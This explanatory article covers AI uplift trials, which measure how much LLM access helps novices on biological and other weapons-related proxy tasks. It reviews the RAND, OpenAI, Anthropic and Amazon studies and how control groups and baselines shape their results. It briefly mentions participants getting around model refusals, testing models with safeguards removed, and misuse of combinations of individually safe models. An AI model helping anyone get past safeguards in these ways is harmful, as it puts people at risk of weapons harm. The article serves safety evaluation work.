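# Uplift studies in which testers may combine the tested AI model with other models and tools

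## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model changes what people can do. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that answers written requests with text or computer code. Researchers have run uplift studies in law, education and software engineering. Those relevant to AI safety test whether a model could help someone make progress towards a biological weapon, or break into a computer network, when they would have failed with a search engine. Developers have tied safety commitments to this question. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic has made a similar pledge about chemical, biological,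 radiological and nuclear weapons.

Uplift is how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, relative to a stated alternative. The change can be zero or negative, although the word suggests improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, avoids the term for that reason and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". Organisations also disagree about whose performance "uplift" describes. OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next, with no human participants.

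### Benchmarks, red teams and controlled trials

Most safety testing of AI models involves no comparison between people. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model works through by itself, and its scores let developers compare models cheaply and repeatedly. Red teaming resembles misuse more closely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as a search by dedicated people for a system's vulnerabilities and ways to abuse it. These people can adapt their attempts as they learn, so they find problems that no fixed test covers. But failing to find a problem does little to prove that none exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs, and that results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and whether the model has tools.

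Neither benchmarks nor red-teaming can show how much a person gains from using a model. A model can score high on a benchmark even if a novice can't get the same answers from it or act on them. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that a red-teaming exercise typically ends when the model produces harmful text, and the report on it seldom covers what the same people could have done with an ordinary web search. If a red team gets a model to give instructions that any university library also holds, the team has found a real flaw in the model's safeguards, but the uplift may still be zero.

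An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who don't, usually in a randomised controlled trial. The researchers randomly assign participants to two or more arms, which are groups whose members have the same tools and work under the same conditions. One arm has the tested model, the model whose contribution the study measures. Another arm does not, and the control condition is whatever this comparison group may use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives the example of a comparison group that has only web search. Because assignment is random, a difference in results between the arms that is too large to be explained by chance suggests that the difference in tools caused it.

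*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices (people with minimal laboratory experience) worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The LLM arm could use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The Internet arm could use Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and similar sites, and could read discussion forums but not post to them. The researchers blocked LLMs for this arm on the study's laptops and on the network.

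Researchers cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they assign a harmless proxy task that draws on similar skills. Success on the proxy may not predict success on the real task, and Vaccaro and colleagues regard some doubt about this as unavoidable. They outline a partial remedy in which researchers score every task on traits such as the expertise and time it demands, then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. In their appendix, they would accept a correlation of 0.25, at which uplift on the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the target. Because nobody can run the harmful task, researchers can only do this check between harmless tasks.

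### Estimand, difference and ratio

The question "How much does the model help?" is too vague for a trial, so statisticians ask for an estimand, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. *The estimands framework*, a primer for medical researchers, lists five parts: the population, the treatment conditions, the outcome, the summary measure, and the handling of events that interfere after the trial has begun. In an uplift study, the population might be biology graduates with no laboratory experience, the conditions a set of tools with and without the tested model, and the outcome whether a tester finishes a task within a day. Interfering events include a tester never opening the model they were given and a control participant using a forbidden chatbot. When some testers never use the model, the effect of offering it differs from its effect on those who use it, and *Principles and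 Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the two separately.

The summary measure sounds like a formality and can change the headline. One choice is a difference: the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio instead,

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI,

so that a U of 1 means no change, a U of 5 means a fivefold improvement, and anything below 1 means that people did worse with the model. The values they list for published studies of harmful tasks run from 0.94 to 2.5. They like the ratio because it has no units, which lets a reader set an accuracy score beside a speed. That advantage is smaller than it looks when the performance measure is a grader's mark. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 doubles the mark; renumber the same scale from 0 to 4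 and the mark triples.

Which of two effects is larger can also depend on whether they are measured as a difference or a ratio. If one model raises the success rate from 1% to 4%, the ratio is 4 and the difference is 3 percentage points. If another raises it from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 20 points. If 1,000 people try the task, the first model yields 30 extra successes and the second yields 200.

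Ratios and differences can also rank gains in opposite orders in published results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. The mean score on a virology test was 0.051 for the internet group and 0.277 for the LLM group, and on a test about human pathogens it was 0.104 and 0.413. The gain was larger on the virology test by ratio (5.4 against 4.0) but larger on the human pathogens test by difference (31 percentage points against 23). On a third test, of long-form virology questions, the internet group scored 0.582 and the LLM group 0.534, a gap that could be due to chance. The internet group's score on this test was so high that even a perfect score of 1 from the LLM group would have produced a ratio of only 1.7.

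The same paper's headline figure, that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one arm by the odds in the other. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an ordinary ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. The two kinds of ratio are fairly close when success is rare, but they diverge as it becomes more common. For example, an increase from 40% to 60% gives an odds ratio of 2.25 but an ordinary ratio of 1.5.

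Medical researchers faced this problem long ago and chose to report both kinds of measure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the main reporting standard for randomised trials, asks for an absolute and a relative effect whenever the outcome is yes or no. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of that standard, explains that ratios tend to vary less between populations with different baseline risks, so they apply better to new settings, but that a ratio alone exaggerates an effect on a rare outcome. Success at a dangerous task may be rare, so this warning matters for uplift studies. Even in medicine, few trials follow the advice; *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both measures. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests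 the simpler remedy of reporting each arm's success rate beside whichever measure the researchers prefer.

The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody in the control group succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite in this case and call it a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone to do a task they could not do without it. They would give such a result the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true success rate without the model is zero. But when all ten members of a control group fail, their true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and one lucky success in the group with the model would raise the flag. Published studies have used groups this small. Vaccaro and colleagues list some with eight or ten people per condition, although they want trials to have a 95%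 chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. The difference between the two success rates stays finite even when the control group's rate is zero, so a rise from 0% to 4% is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error that depends on the sample.

### Control condition and baseline

Any of these measures depends on what the comparison group had, and here two ideas often share one name. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, keep them apart. A control condition belongs to a single study: it is what that study's comparison group may use, and it identifies the effect of the model within that study. A baseline is the reference point against which people judge uplift across studies or over time. (Some researchers also say "baseline" for a test that participants take before the trial starts, a third meaning best left aside.)

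The measured uplift depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. Suppose novices complete a task 10% of the time with web search, 25% of the time with web search and a freely downloadable model, and 30% of the time when they also have the tested model. A trial whose control group has only web search would find an uplift of 20 percentage points for the two models together. An official deciding about the tested model's release may care more about what it adds to the tools people already have, including the downloadable model, and that uplift is 5 points. Both figures are correct, but a reader who takes the 20 points for the effect of the release is mistaken, however carefully the trial was randomised.

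Paskov and colleagues based their account on interviews. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 people with experience of uplift studies on LLMs and interviewed 16 of them for 30 to 70 minutes each. They began with people who had published studies and with staff of AI developers, then asked each interviewee for further names (snowball sampling). Two readers independently sorted each transcript by theme. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised trials and six were on biology. The median number of participants was 110, and the range was from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, and would be hard to learn about except by interview.

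The sample has gaps. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, 13 were men, and only one worked for an AI company, although the researchers tried several times to recruit more. The researchers did not calculate how well the two readers of each transcript agreed, explaining that they were looking for recurring themes rather than a count. The interviews are good evidence that people who run uplift studies struggle to choose a comparison group, but only experiments can show how much a different choice would have changed any particular result.

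### Why testers get other models and tools

Uplift is hard to measure partly because an LLM adds to the tools people already use instead of replacing any single one. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of programmers, who had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Someone who intends harm would also have other tools. These might include open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw because anyone can download and run their parameters. They might also include a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The outside toolkit is everything that testers may use besides the tested model, including web search, other models, code execution and specialised software.

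A study that gives testers only the tested model can miss what they could do by combining it with other models and tools. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) concluded in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models that developers judge safe individually can be misused in combination, and that red teaming should extend beyond single models. The comparison group needs realistic tools as well. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions, one of which is people without AI who keep their search engines and documentation, because removing these would make the unaided group look artificially weak. For tests of a model's maximum capability, the Frontier Model Forum allows all available tools, but asks evaluators to match them to a specific kind of attacker and not to assume one with unlimited resources.

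Letting testers use outside tools makes an uplift study more realistic but makes its result harder to attribute. If both arms have the same outside tools and only one has the tested model, random assignment still isolates the effect of adding that model to those tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is therefore too strong as a general rule. It lists web search and other AI tools, when participants use them alongside the assigned one, among the threats to a valid trial because they prevent researchers from attributing the result to the system under study. The trial does not show how the model would have performed alone or with different tools, or which tool was responsible when a tester succeeded. Often the arms differ by more than one tool, and then the trial cannot isolate even the effect of adding the tested model. The 2025 laboratory trial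 gave its LLM arm models from three companies at once, so its result reflects their combined effect and cannot be attributed to any single developer's model. Readers of an uplift figure from a study with outside tools therefore need to know what the comparison was and which models or tools the effect can be credited to.

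## What comparison groups were allowed to use in published studies

In most published studies of AI misuse, the control group had the internet and no AI model. Researchers have meant different things by "the internet", and some have enforced the ban on AI much more strictly than others. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the American research organisation RAND in which teams planned fictional attacks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 people who worked alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run several trials, and the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) outlines the design of one from 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta,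 Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's results beside its own larger study, which Amazon staff ran with the firm Nemesys Insights. It also lists a 2023 classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues.

| Study | Year | Participants | Control group's tools | Treatment group's tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues' classroom exercise | 2023 | About three groups of non-scientists | No control group | Chatbots | No estimate of uplift |
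| Mouton and colleagues | 2024 | 15 teams of three, 12 of them in the main comparison | Internet, in English only; no dark web or print | The same, plus one of two LLMs | 0.22 points lower with an LLM on a 9-point scale (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Internet, with all generative AI banned | Internet and GPT-4 | Accuracy higher by 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) on a 10-point scale; not significant |
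| Anthropic's Claude 3 trial, as listed by Gupta and colleagues | 2024 | 30 experts in three arms | Not given in that list | Claude 3, in a standard and a "helpful-only" version | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 trial, as described by the Future of Life Institute | 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | "Only basic internet resources" | The same, plus Claude without safeguards | 2.53 times (Opus 4) and 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
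| Gupta and colleagues | 2026 | 527 non-specialists | Internet through a traditional search engine | An unreleased model | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |

The classroom exercise showed that chatbots could give hazardous information to people without scientific training. It had no control group, so it could not measure uplift.

### RAND's internet-only teams

RAND's researchers asked 15 cells of three people each to plan a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. The main comparison involved 12 cells, three for each scenario. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that the researchers call LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. No cell could use the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English. These shared limits did not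 favour either side, but they left the internet-only cells with less than a real group could find in a library.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), so that a plan that was strong in one area and very weak in the other still scored low. The four internet-only cells averaged 3.52 and the eight cells with a model averaged 3.30. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide 64% of the time. That p-value applies only to these 12 cells, although later summaries often cite it for all 15.

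Each scenario had one control cell, so a single unusual team could change the result. The researchers suspected that the internet-only cell in the fourth scenario, which spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, had underperformed. Leaving out that scenario raises the internet-only average to 3.70 and lowers the average with a model to 3.14, so the gap grows from 0.22 to 0.56 points.

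Some cells with a model worked much like the control cells. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to web searches. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. The study therefore measured what two models from summer 2023, with their safeguards on, added to web search. Its results are a poor guide to what the same models would have added without safeguards.

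The three remaining cells all had a model. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The third cell, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, had the highest score. However, only four experts graded its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers credited the cell's success mainly to careful reading of academic papers. None of these three cells had an internet-only counterpart of similar background, so their scores indicate how much teams differed but can't be used to measure what a model added.

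Walsh (2024), in an article on the limitations of such studies, quotes the RAND researchers as concluding that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. That is a stronger claim than the report makes. Mouton and colleagues write that their results could not disprove the risk, and they estimate that their sample could detect a change of about one point on the nine-point scale, more than four times the gap they found. Almost two years later, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also written for RAND, argued that newer models do raise the risk. They blame a false sense of security on flawed assessments, especially those that assume an attacker needs tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to put in writing. Their evidence includes the case of a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex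 chemical work. Their argument is about how much weight to give a test of written plans, and it could be right even if the comparison between RAND's cells was fair.

### OpenAI's ban on generative AI

In OpenAI's study, control participants could use search engines, online databases, articles and anything they already knew. They were disqualified if they used any generative AI, including ChatGPT, other companies' models and the AI features of search engines, such as Google's Search Generative Experience. The experts worked at a secure site, where a proctor watched their screens and staff confiscated their phones. The students also worked in live, proctored sessions, but without these extra measures.

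The experts had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half had only the internet. Everyone had up to five hours for five written research tasks, and the human graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4. Accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness scores were higher by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes, although it notes that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. Its researchers interpreted the result as "at most a mild uplift".

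The gap between experts and students has more than one possible cause, because the two groups had different versions of the model. Experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Neither version could browse the web or run code.

About half of the students used LLMs every day outside the study, while very few of the experts did. The control condition therefore took away a familiar tool from many students but changed little for most experts. Students working without a chatbot are a reasonable approximation of how students worked a few years earlier, but a weaker one of how these students would normally research a difficult question in 2024.

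Participants with GPT-4 also opened fewer web pages per question than the control group, and a small but notable share either never used the model or used only the model. The trial therefore estimates the effect of being offered GPT-4, including the effect of any web searching that people gave up as a result. The gain might have been different if participants with the model had searched as much as the control group.

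Secondary accounts can misreport whether a study had a control group. In their review of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues write that the assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic relied on qualitative judgments without control groups or randomisation, but a table in their own appendix lists OpenAI's study as a randomised trial and several of Anthropic's as controlled trials.

### Anthropic's "basic internet resources"

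Anthropic's 2024 trial had 30 experts in three arms. It tested the standard version of Claude 3, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a version trained only to be helpful. According to Gupta and colleagues, this trial found no significant uplift, and a 2025 laboratory trial with eight participants found no evidence of uplift.

The better-known trial of 2025 produced larger differences between groups. Contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, each group had eight to ten members, the control group had "only basic internet resources", and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored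 1.70 times as high.

"Basic" could mean a search engine with or without AI answers, and it could include or exclude scientific journals behind a paywall. This ambiguity matters because the control group's score is the denominator of the ratio. If better resources had raised that score by half without changing the score of the people with Claude, the ratio for Opus 4 would have fallen from 2.53 to 1.69, almost identical to Sonnet 4's.

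Developers often leave out details of their study methods. Paskov and colleagues name Anthropic as an example of a company that omits key details for safety reasons. One researcher they interviewed complained that reports published with new models often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning task. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the Claude 4 trial in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. They consider such trials valuable, but less so when outsiders cannot examine the method.

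STREAM mainly concerns benchmarks, but some of its rules also suit control groups. Where a test compares a model with people, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe who the people were, how they were recruited, how they performed and how the testers drew out that performance. If a detail could help an attacker, they would let the developer withhold it from the public and show it to an independent body, which would publish a statement. A control group's tools should rarely need that protection, because an attacker gains nothing useful from knowing which search engine the group used or whether its AI answers were on.

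The trial was one of several biological tests for Claude 4. Anthropic's system card, its report on the model's safety tests, also covers expert red-teaming and written and image-based virology questions. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections, a decision it called precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. Because a weak control group tends to make uplift look larger, a loosely described one weakens the case for a precautionary decision less than it would weaken a claim that a model is safe.

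*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes a more recent Anthropic trial, this one in virology. Mean scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 among people who used the model as an agent that carried out steps by itself. The ratio is about 2.5, nearly the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but this does not mean the two models gave equal help, because participants in the Opus 4 trial were asked for an acquisition plan instead. The control score is also hard to interpret without knowing what those participants could consult.

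In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found a human uplift trial only at Anthropic. It listed no trial for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI or OpenAI. OpenAI's entry is "none" despite the GPT-4 study, presumably because the comparison concerned more recent models.

### Creating a plan and revising one

In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. They recruited people with some relevant coursework but no completed degree in the field, and set no minimum for the nuclear scenario. They report 527 participants, but the group sizes in their results add up to 531. Experts scored each plan at least four times without knowing which plans involved the model.

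Each scenario had a control-only group, which wrote plans in a six-hour session without the model, and a treatment-only group, which wrote them with it. A crossover group wrote plans without the model and returned for a four-hour session to revise them with it. The design gives estimates of generative uplift, which is how much better people's plans are when they have the model from the start, and revisionist uplift, which is how much the crossover group's plans improve after revision.

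Only the estimate of generative uplift has a proper control. No group revised its plans in a second session with a search engine alone, so the estimate of revisionist uplift includes whatever people would gain from four more hours and a second look. Inviting the control-only group to a second session would have separated that gain from the model's effect.

Gupta and colleagues called uplift material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale, with a statistically significant difference, in both comparisons. Because scores also had to rise in the generative comparison, extra time for revision could not by itself lead to a finding of material uplift. Only the radiological domain met this standard, and its clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans that people wrote with the model from the start. In the chemical domain, revision with the model improved the operational side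 of plans but not the science. In at least one domain, creating plans with the model and revising them with it changed scores significantly in opposite directions, so a study of only one comparison would have missed the opposite effect in the other.

The study also shows that a model's answers alone are a poor measure of uplift. Experts rated 69% of the model-assisted content in the chemical domain as equal to expert instruction or better, yet the researchers found no material uplift there. Amazon then trained the model to address the weaknesses found in the radiological domain and updated its content filters. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

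Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as an increase over what people can achieve with "other publicly available research or tools", such as ordinary internet search, open literature and community forums. The definition is broad enough to include free chatbots and open-weight models, but the control group had only the internet through a traditional search engine. The study therefore tested for uplift over a narrower set of tools than the definition covers.

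That mismatch weakens the positive finding more than the negative ones. In the radiological domain, people did better with the model than with a search engine, but they might have done equally well with a chatbot that anyone could already use. In that case, the new model added little to what the public had. In the other three domains, better tools would probably have raised the control group's scores and made material uplift even harder to find. That assumes chatbots help, which they don't always do. RAND's cells with LLM B scored below the internet-only cells, though the difference could be chance. With only about 45 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real effect.

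It is also unclear whether the treatment group in Amazon's study could search the web, because Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model were "instead" given public tools. In the RAND and OpenAI studies, the treatment group had both a model and the internet. If Amazon's treatment group had the model in place of a search engine, the study measured whether a model is better than search, and could have missed the benefit of using both.

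Developers' policies differ on what the baseline includes. Gupta and colleagues compared several of these policies and found that Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet. A control group with only a search engine would have fewer resources than that baseline allows.

### Why "internet only" is no longer one condition

"Internet only" is still the most common condition for control groups in published studies, but Paskov and colleagues heard of some groups that could also consult human experts or use other software. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial and in the study of biology tests worked under versions of the "internet only" condition, which has become harder to define as AI has spread across the web.

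RAND's control cells worked in summer 2023, when ChatGPT was already public. The restrictions Mouton and colleagues list (on language, print and the dark web) would not by themselves have stopped them from using it. By January 2024 OpenAI had to explicitly ban AI features in search engines. Today a search engine may show an AI-written answer above its links, and many of the linked pages may contain chatbot-written text. A control participant can therefore read a model's output without opening a chatbot or breaking a rule. Two studies run a few years apart may have given their participants quite different help, even if both report an "internet only" control.

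Control participants also weaken the comparison when they deliberately break the rules. Paskov and colleagues use "contamination" for cases in which control participants directly use a forbidden AI tool, and "spillover" for cases in which AI influences them through other people, for instance when classmates share strategies. One interviewee contrasted uplift studies, where anyone with a phone can get a chatbot, with drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug.

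When people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured uplift is usually too small, which in a safety test makes the model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose 10% of people complete a task without AI and 30% complete it with AI, a true uplift of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly use a chatbot as good as the tested model, the control group's success rate rises to 15%. The measured uplift is then 15 points, and the ratio of the two groups' success rates falls from 3 to 2.

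Researchers can block AI websites on a network or hand out restricted laptops. Site blocking costs little and works over long studies, but it misses services that aren't on the block list, and participants can bypass it with a phone's data connection. Blocking AI answers in search results removes another source of AI help. This makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because fewer and fewer people outside the study use a web without those answers.

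Close supervision catches more rule-breaking. In OpenAI's study, proctors could see the experts' screens, and none of the experts had a phone. The Amazon study had one facilitator for every 5 to 15 participants, whose listed duties were to check in, solve technical problems and review plans. Close supervision is practical for a five-hour session but not for a seven-week project, so it favours short tasks. The time limit mattered little in OpenAI's study, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish, but a real attacker could take months and would have nobody watching. People may also search more cautiously when someone can see their screen.

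Researchers can reduce spillover by keeping the groups apart, for example by scheduling them at different times or recruiting them from different places. Participants then have fewer chances to swap advice, but they also lose the contact with colleagues they would have in a real laboratory or workplace. If the groups work in different weeks, a search engine or model may change in between, and the researchers may mistake the effect of that change for uplift.

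An amnesty, which lets control participants admit after the study that they used AI without losing their pay or facing another penalty, interferes least with the work itself. Researchers can then exclude their data. Several of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed also favoured rewarding participants for following the rules over relying on detection alone. An amnesty still depends on participants' honesty, and excluding those who confess can create a new bias, because people who break the rules may differ from those who keep them.

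In the same invented trial, 10 of the 100 control participants would succeed without AI, and the true uplift is 20 points. Suppose researchers exclude 25 control participants who admit to using a chatbot. If all 25 would have failed without it, 10 of the remaining 75 succeed, or 13%, and measured uplift is 17 points. If five of the 25 would have succeeded anyway, only five of the remaining 75 succeed, or 7%, and measured uplift is 23 points. Researchers can avoid this bias by analysing everyone in their assigned group, whatever tools they used. The estimate then still includes the effect of the breaches, but researchers can use the admissions to estimate roughly how large that effect might be.

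## Which toolkit should define the counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the tested model, and people without it can still use many others. A control group may therefore be the wrong comparison even if its members follow every rule. Researchers can choose among four main baselines, each suited to a different question.

### Four baselines

The no-AI baseline consists of the internet, books and ordinary software. Researchers can use it to estimate what AI as a whole has added to people's abilities if the treatment group may use any AI. If the treatment group has only the tested model, they can estimate only what that model would add in a world without other AI. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a comparison with people who have only conventional resources as a direct measure of uplift, and most published studies have used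 some version of this comparison.

The current-toolkit baseline contains everything people can use on the day of the decision, including open-weight models. Researchers estimate what the release would add by comparing this toolkit with the same toolkit plus the tested model. The estimate goes out of date quickly because another developer's release can change the baseline within weeks.

The frozen baseline is the toolkit that existed on a fixed date, and it shows how far capability has moved since then. Because the date stays the same, researchers can compare a result from 2026 with one from 2028. The old tools are hard to keep, though. Anyone can store a copy of an open-weight model, but companies update search engines and hosted models without notice. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues in an interview that a hosted model had begun to refuse more requests while the researcher's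 team was still designing its study, and that the team could no longer access the earlier version.

The absolute measure shows whether a person can now do the task, whatever the reason. Strictly speaking, this is not uplift, because it doesn't subtract a baseline. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that if novices with a model perform well below expert level on a key technical task, evaluators may conclude that the task is still a barrier to attackers. That conclusion is safe only if people well below expert level pose no serious danger.

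An absolute measure and an uplift estimate can give opposite impressions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues' criteria for Amazon's study include both. One criterion is whether the model teaches people as well as an experienced instructor with a doctorate, and another is whether it improves people's plans beyond what public tools allow. In the chemical domain, the model did well as an instructor but produced no material uplift.

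### The argument for counting open-weight models

Developers and their critics disagree most about the current-toolkit baseline. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision about releasing a model should turn on what the release changes.
2. What the release changes is the gap between outcomes with the model and outcomes without it.
3. Open-weight models remain available whether or not the release goes ahead.
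4. Open-weight models therefore belong in the baseline.

The first premise seems sound if the only decision is whether to publish a model. But people use uplift studies for other decisions, such as how well to protect the model's parameters from theft or what to tell a government. An official planning defences against biological attacks needs to know how many people could now carry one out, and can't learn that from a finding that the latest model added two percentage points.

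The premise also applies to benefits. If a similar model is already free to download, a new release adds little danger, but it also adds little benefit, because the scientists and students it would help could use the existing model. A developer who weighs the *extra* risk of a release against its *total* benefits makes the release look better than it is.

The second premise assumes that everything else stays fixed when a model is released, which is true in a trial but less true outside it. A release may prompt rivals to release their own models sooner, and people get better at using a model after it comes out. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often blur the difference between how well people do with a model now and how well they would do in a few years if the developer released it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that better prompting or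 software can bring out abilities that nobody could reach at launch. It suggests that developers add a safety margin or treat their results as valid for a limited time. A gap measured before release therefore estimates the model's effect in its first weeks, and may be a poor guide to its effect over several years.

The third premise is sound for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. It is weaker for models hosted by other companies, because those companies can withdraw them, restrict them to approved users or strengthen their safeguards. The argument therefore does not justify adding every rival's chatbot to the baseline.

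Even an open-weight model can be available to everyone but used by few, so availability alone is not enough to put it in the baseline. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, and setting one up takes some skill. An AI company employee told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably gain little from it at first, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. Some people do not use a model even when researchers give it to them, as OpenAI found in its GPT-4 trial.

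In an invented example, 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 40% with an open-weight model, and 42% with a new model released as an easy-to-use phone app. If only one novice in five would find and set up the open-weight model unprompted, the success rate before the release is 16% (a fifth of 40% plus four-fifths of 10%). If everyone then uses the app, the release adds 26 points. But a trial that installs the open-weight model on every control participant's laptop and shows them how to use it would put the baseline at 40% and the uplift at 2 points.

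Researchers can avoid this error by letting the control group use open-weight models without setting them up for participants. Whether they should depends on whose uplift the study aims to estimate. A determined attacker with months to prepare would search harder for tools than a paid volunteer with an afternoon, so a laptop with the model already installed may be more realistic for that attacker.

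Adding a tool can also make people do worse. In RAND's exercise, teams with one of the two models lost time checking its answers. Suppose 25% of people succeed with an open-weight model, 45% with the tested model alone, and 40% with both, because some of them waste hours on conflicting advice. A trial that makes one group use both models and the other use only the open-weight one would measure an uplift of 15 points, but people who switched to the tested model would gain 20. Participants should therefore be free to ignore any tool they have.

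The tools may also complement each other. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas and another that is good at working out the details. If 10% of people succeed without either model, 12% with either one and 40% with both, the tested model alone adds 2 percentage points over a no-AI baseline, but it adds 28 points when the baseline includes the other model. A current-toolkit baseline can therefore raise the measured uplift, so it is not simply a way for developers to report smaller numbers.

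### Two firms in the same week

The most serious problem with the current-toolkit baseline arises when models are close substitutes. Suppose two firms release equally capable models in the same week. Without either model, 10% of people succeed at a harmful task. With either one, 40% succeed, and with both, 42%. For simplicity, assume that all earlier AI was useless for this task, so 10% also succeed with the internet alone.

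| Baseline | What each firm reports | What the two releases did together | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | An uplift of 30 points | An uplift of 32 points | Each firm for 30 points, a total of 60, which counts 28 points twice |
| Everything available, including the other firm's model | An uplift of 2 points | An uplift of 32 points, though the firms' figures add up to 4 | Each firm for 2 points, and nobody for the other 28 |
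| Toolkit frozen before that week | An uplift of 30 points for its own model | An uplift of 32 points | The two firms jointly for 32 points |
| No comparison | 40% of people succeed with its model | 42% of people succeed | Each firm for supplying a tool with which 40% succeed, including the 10% who needed no help |

With the current-toolkit baseline, both firms' reports are accurate. Success would have fallen by only 2 points if either firm alone had withheld its model, but by 32 if both had. The 28 points that neither firm reports result from the two decisions together, so a study of either decision alone cannot measure them.

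The timing of the studies also matters. If one firm releases its model on Monday and the other on Friday, the Monday firm's study shows 30 points and the Friday firm's shows 2. These figures add up to 32, but two equal models get very different results because they were released four days apart. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each firm 16 points, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This is a fair way to divide responsibility for something that has already happened, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because neither firm could change success by 16 points through its own decision alone.

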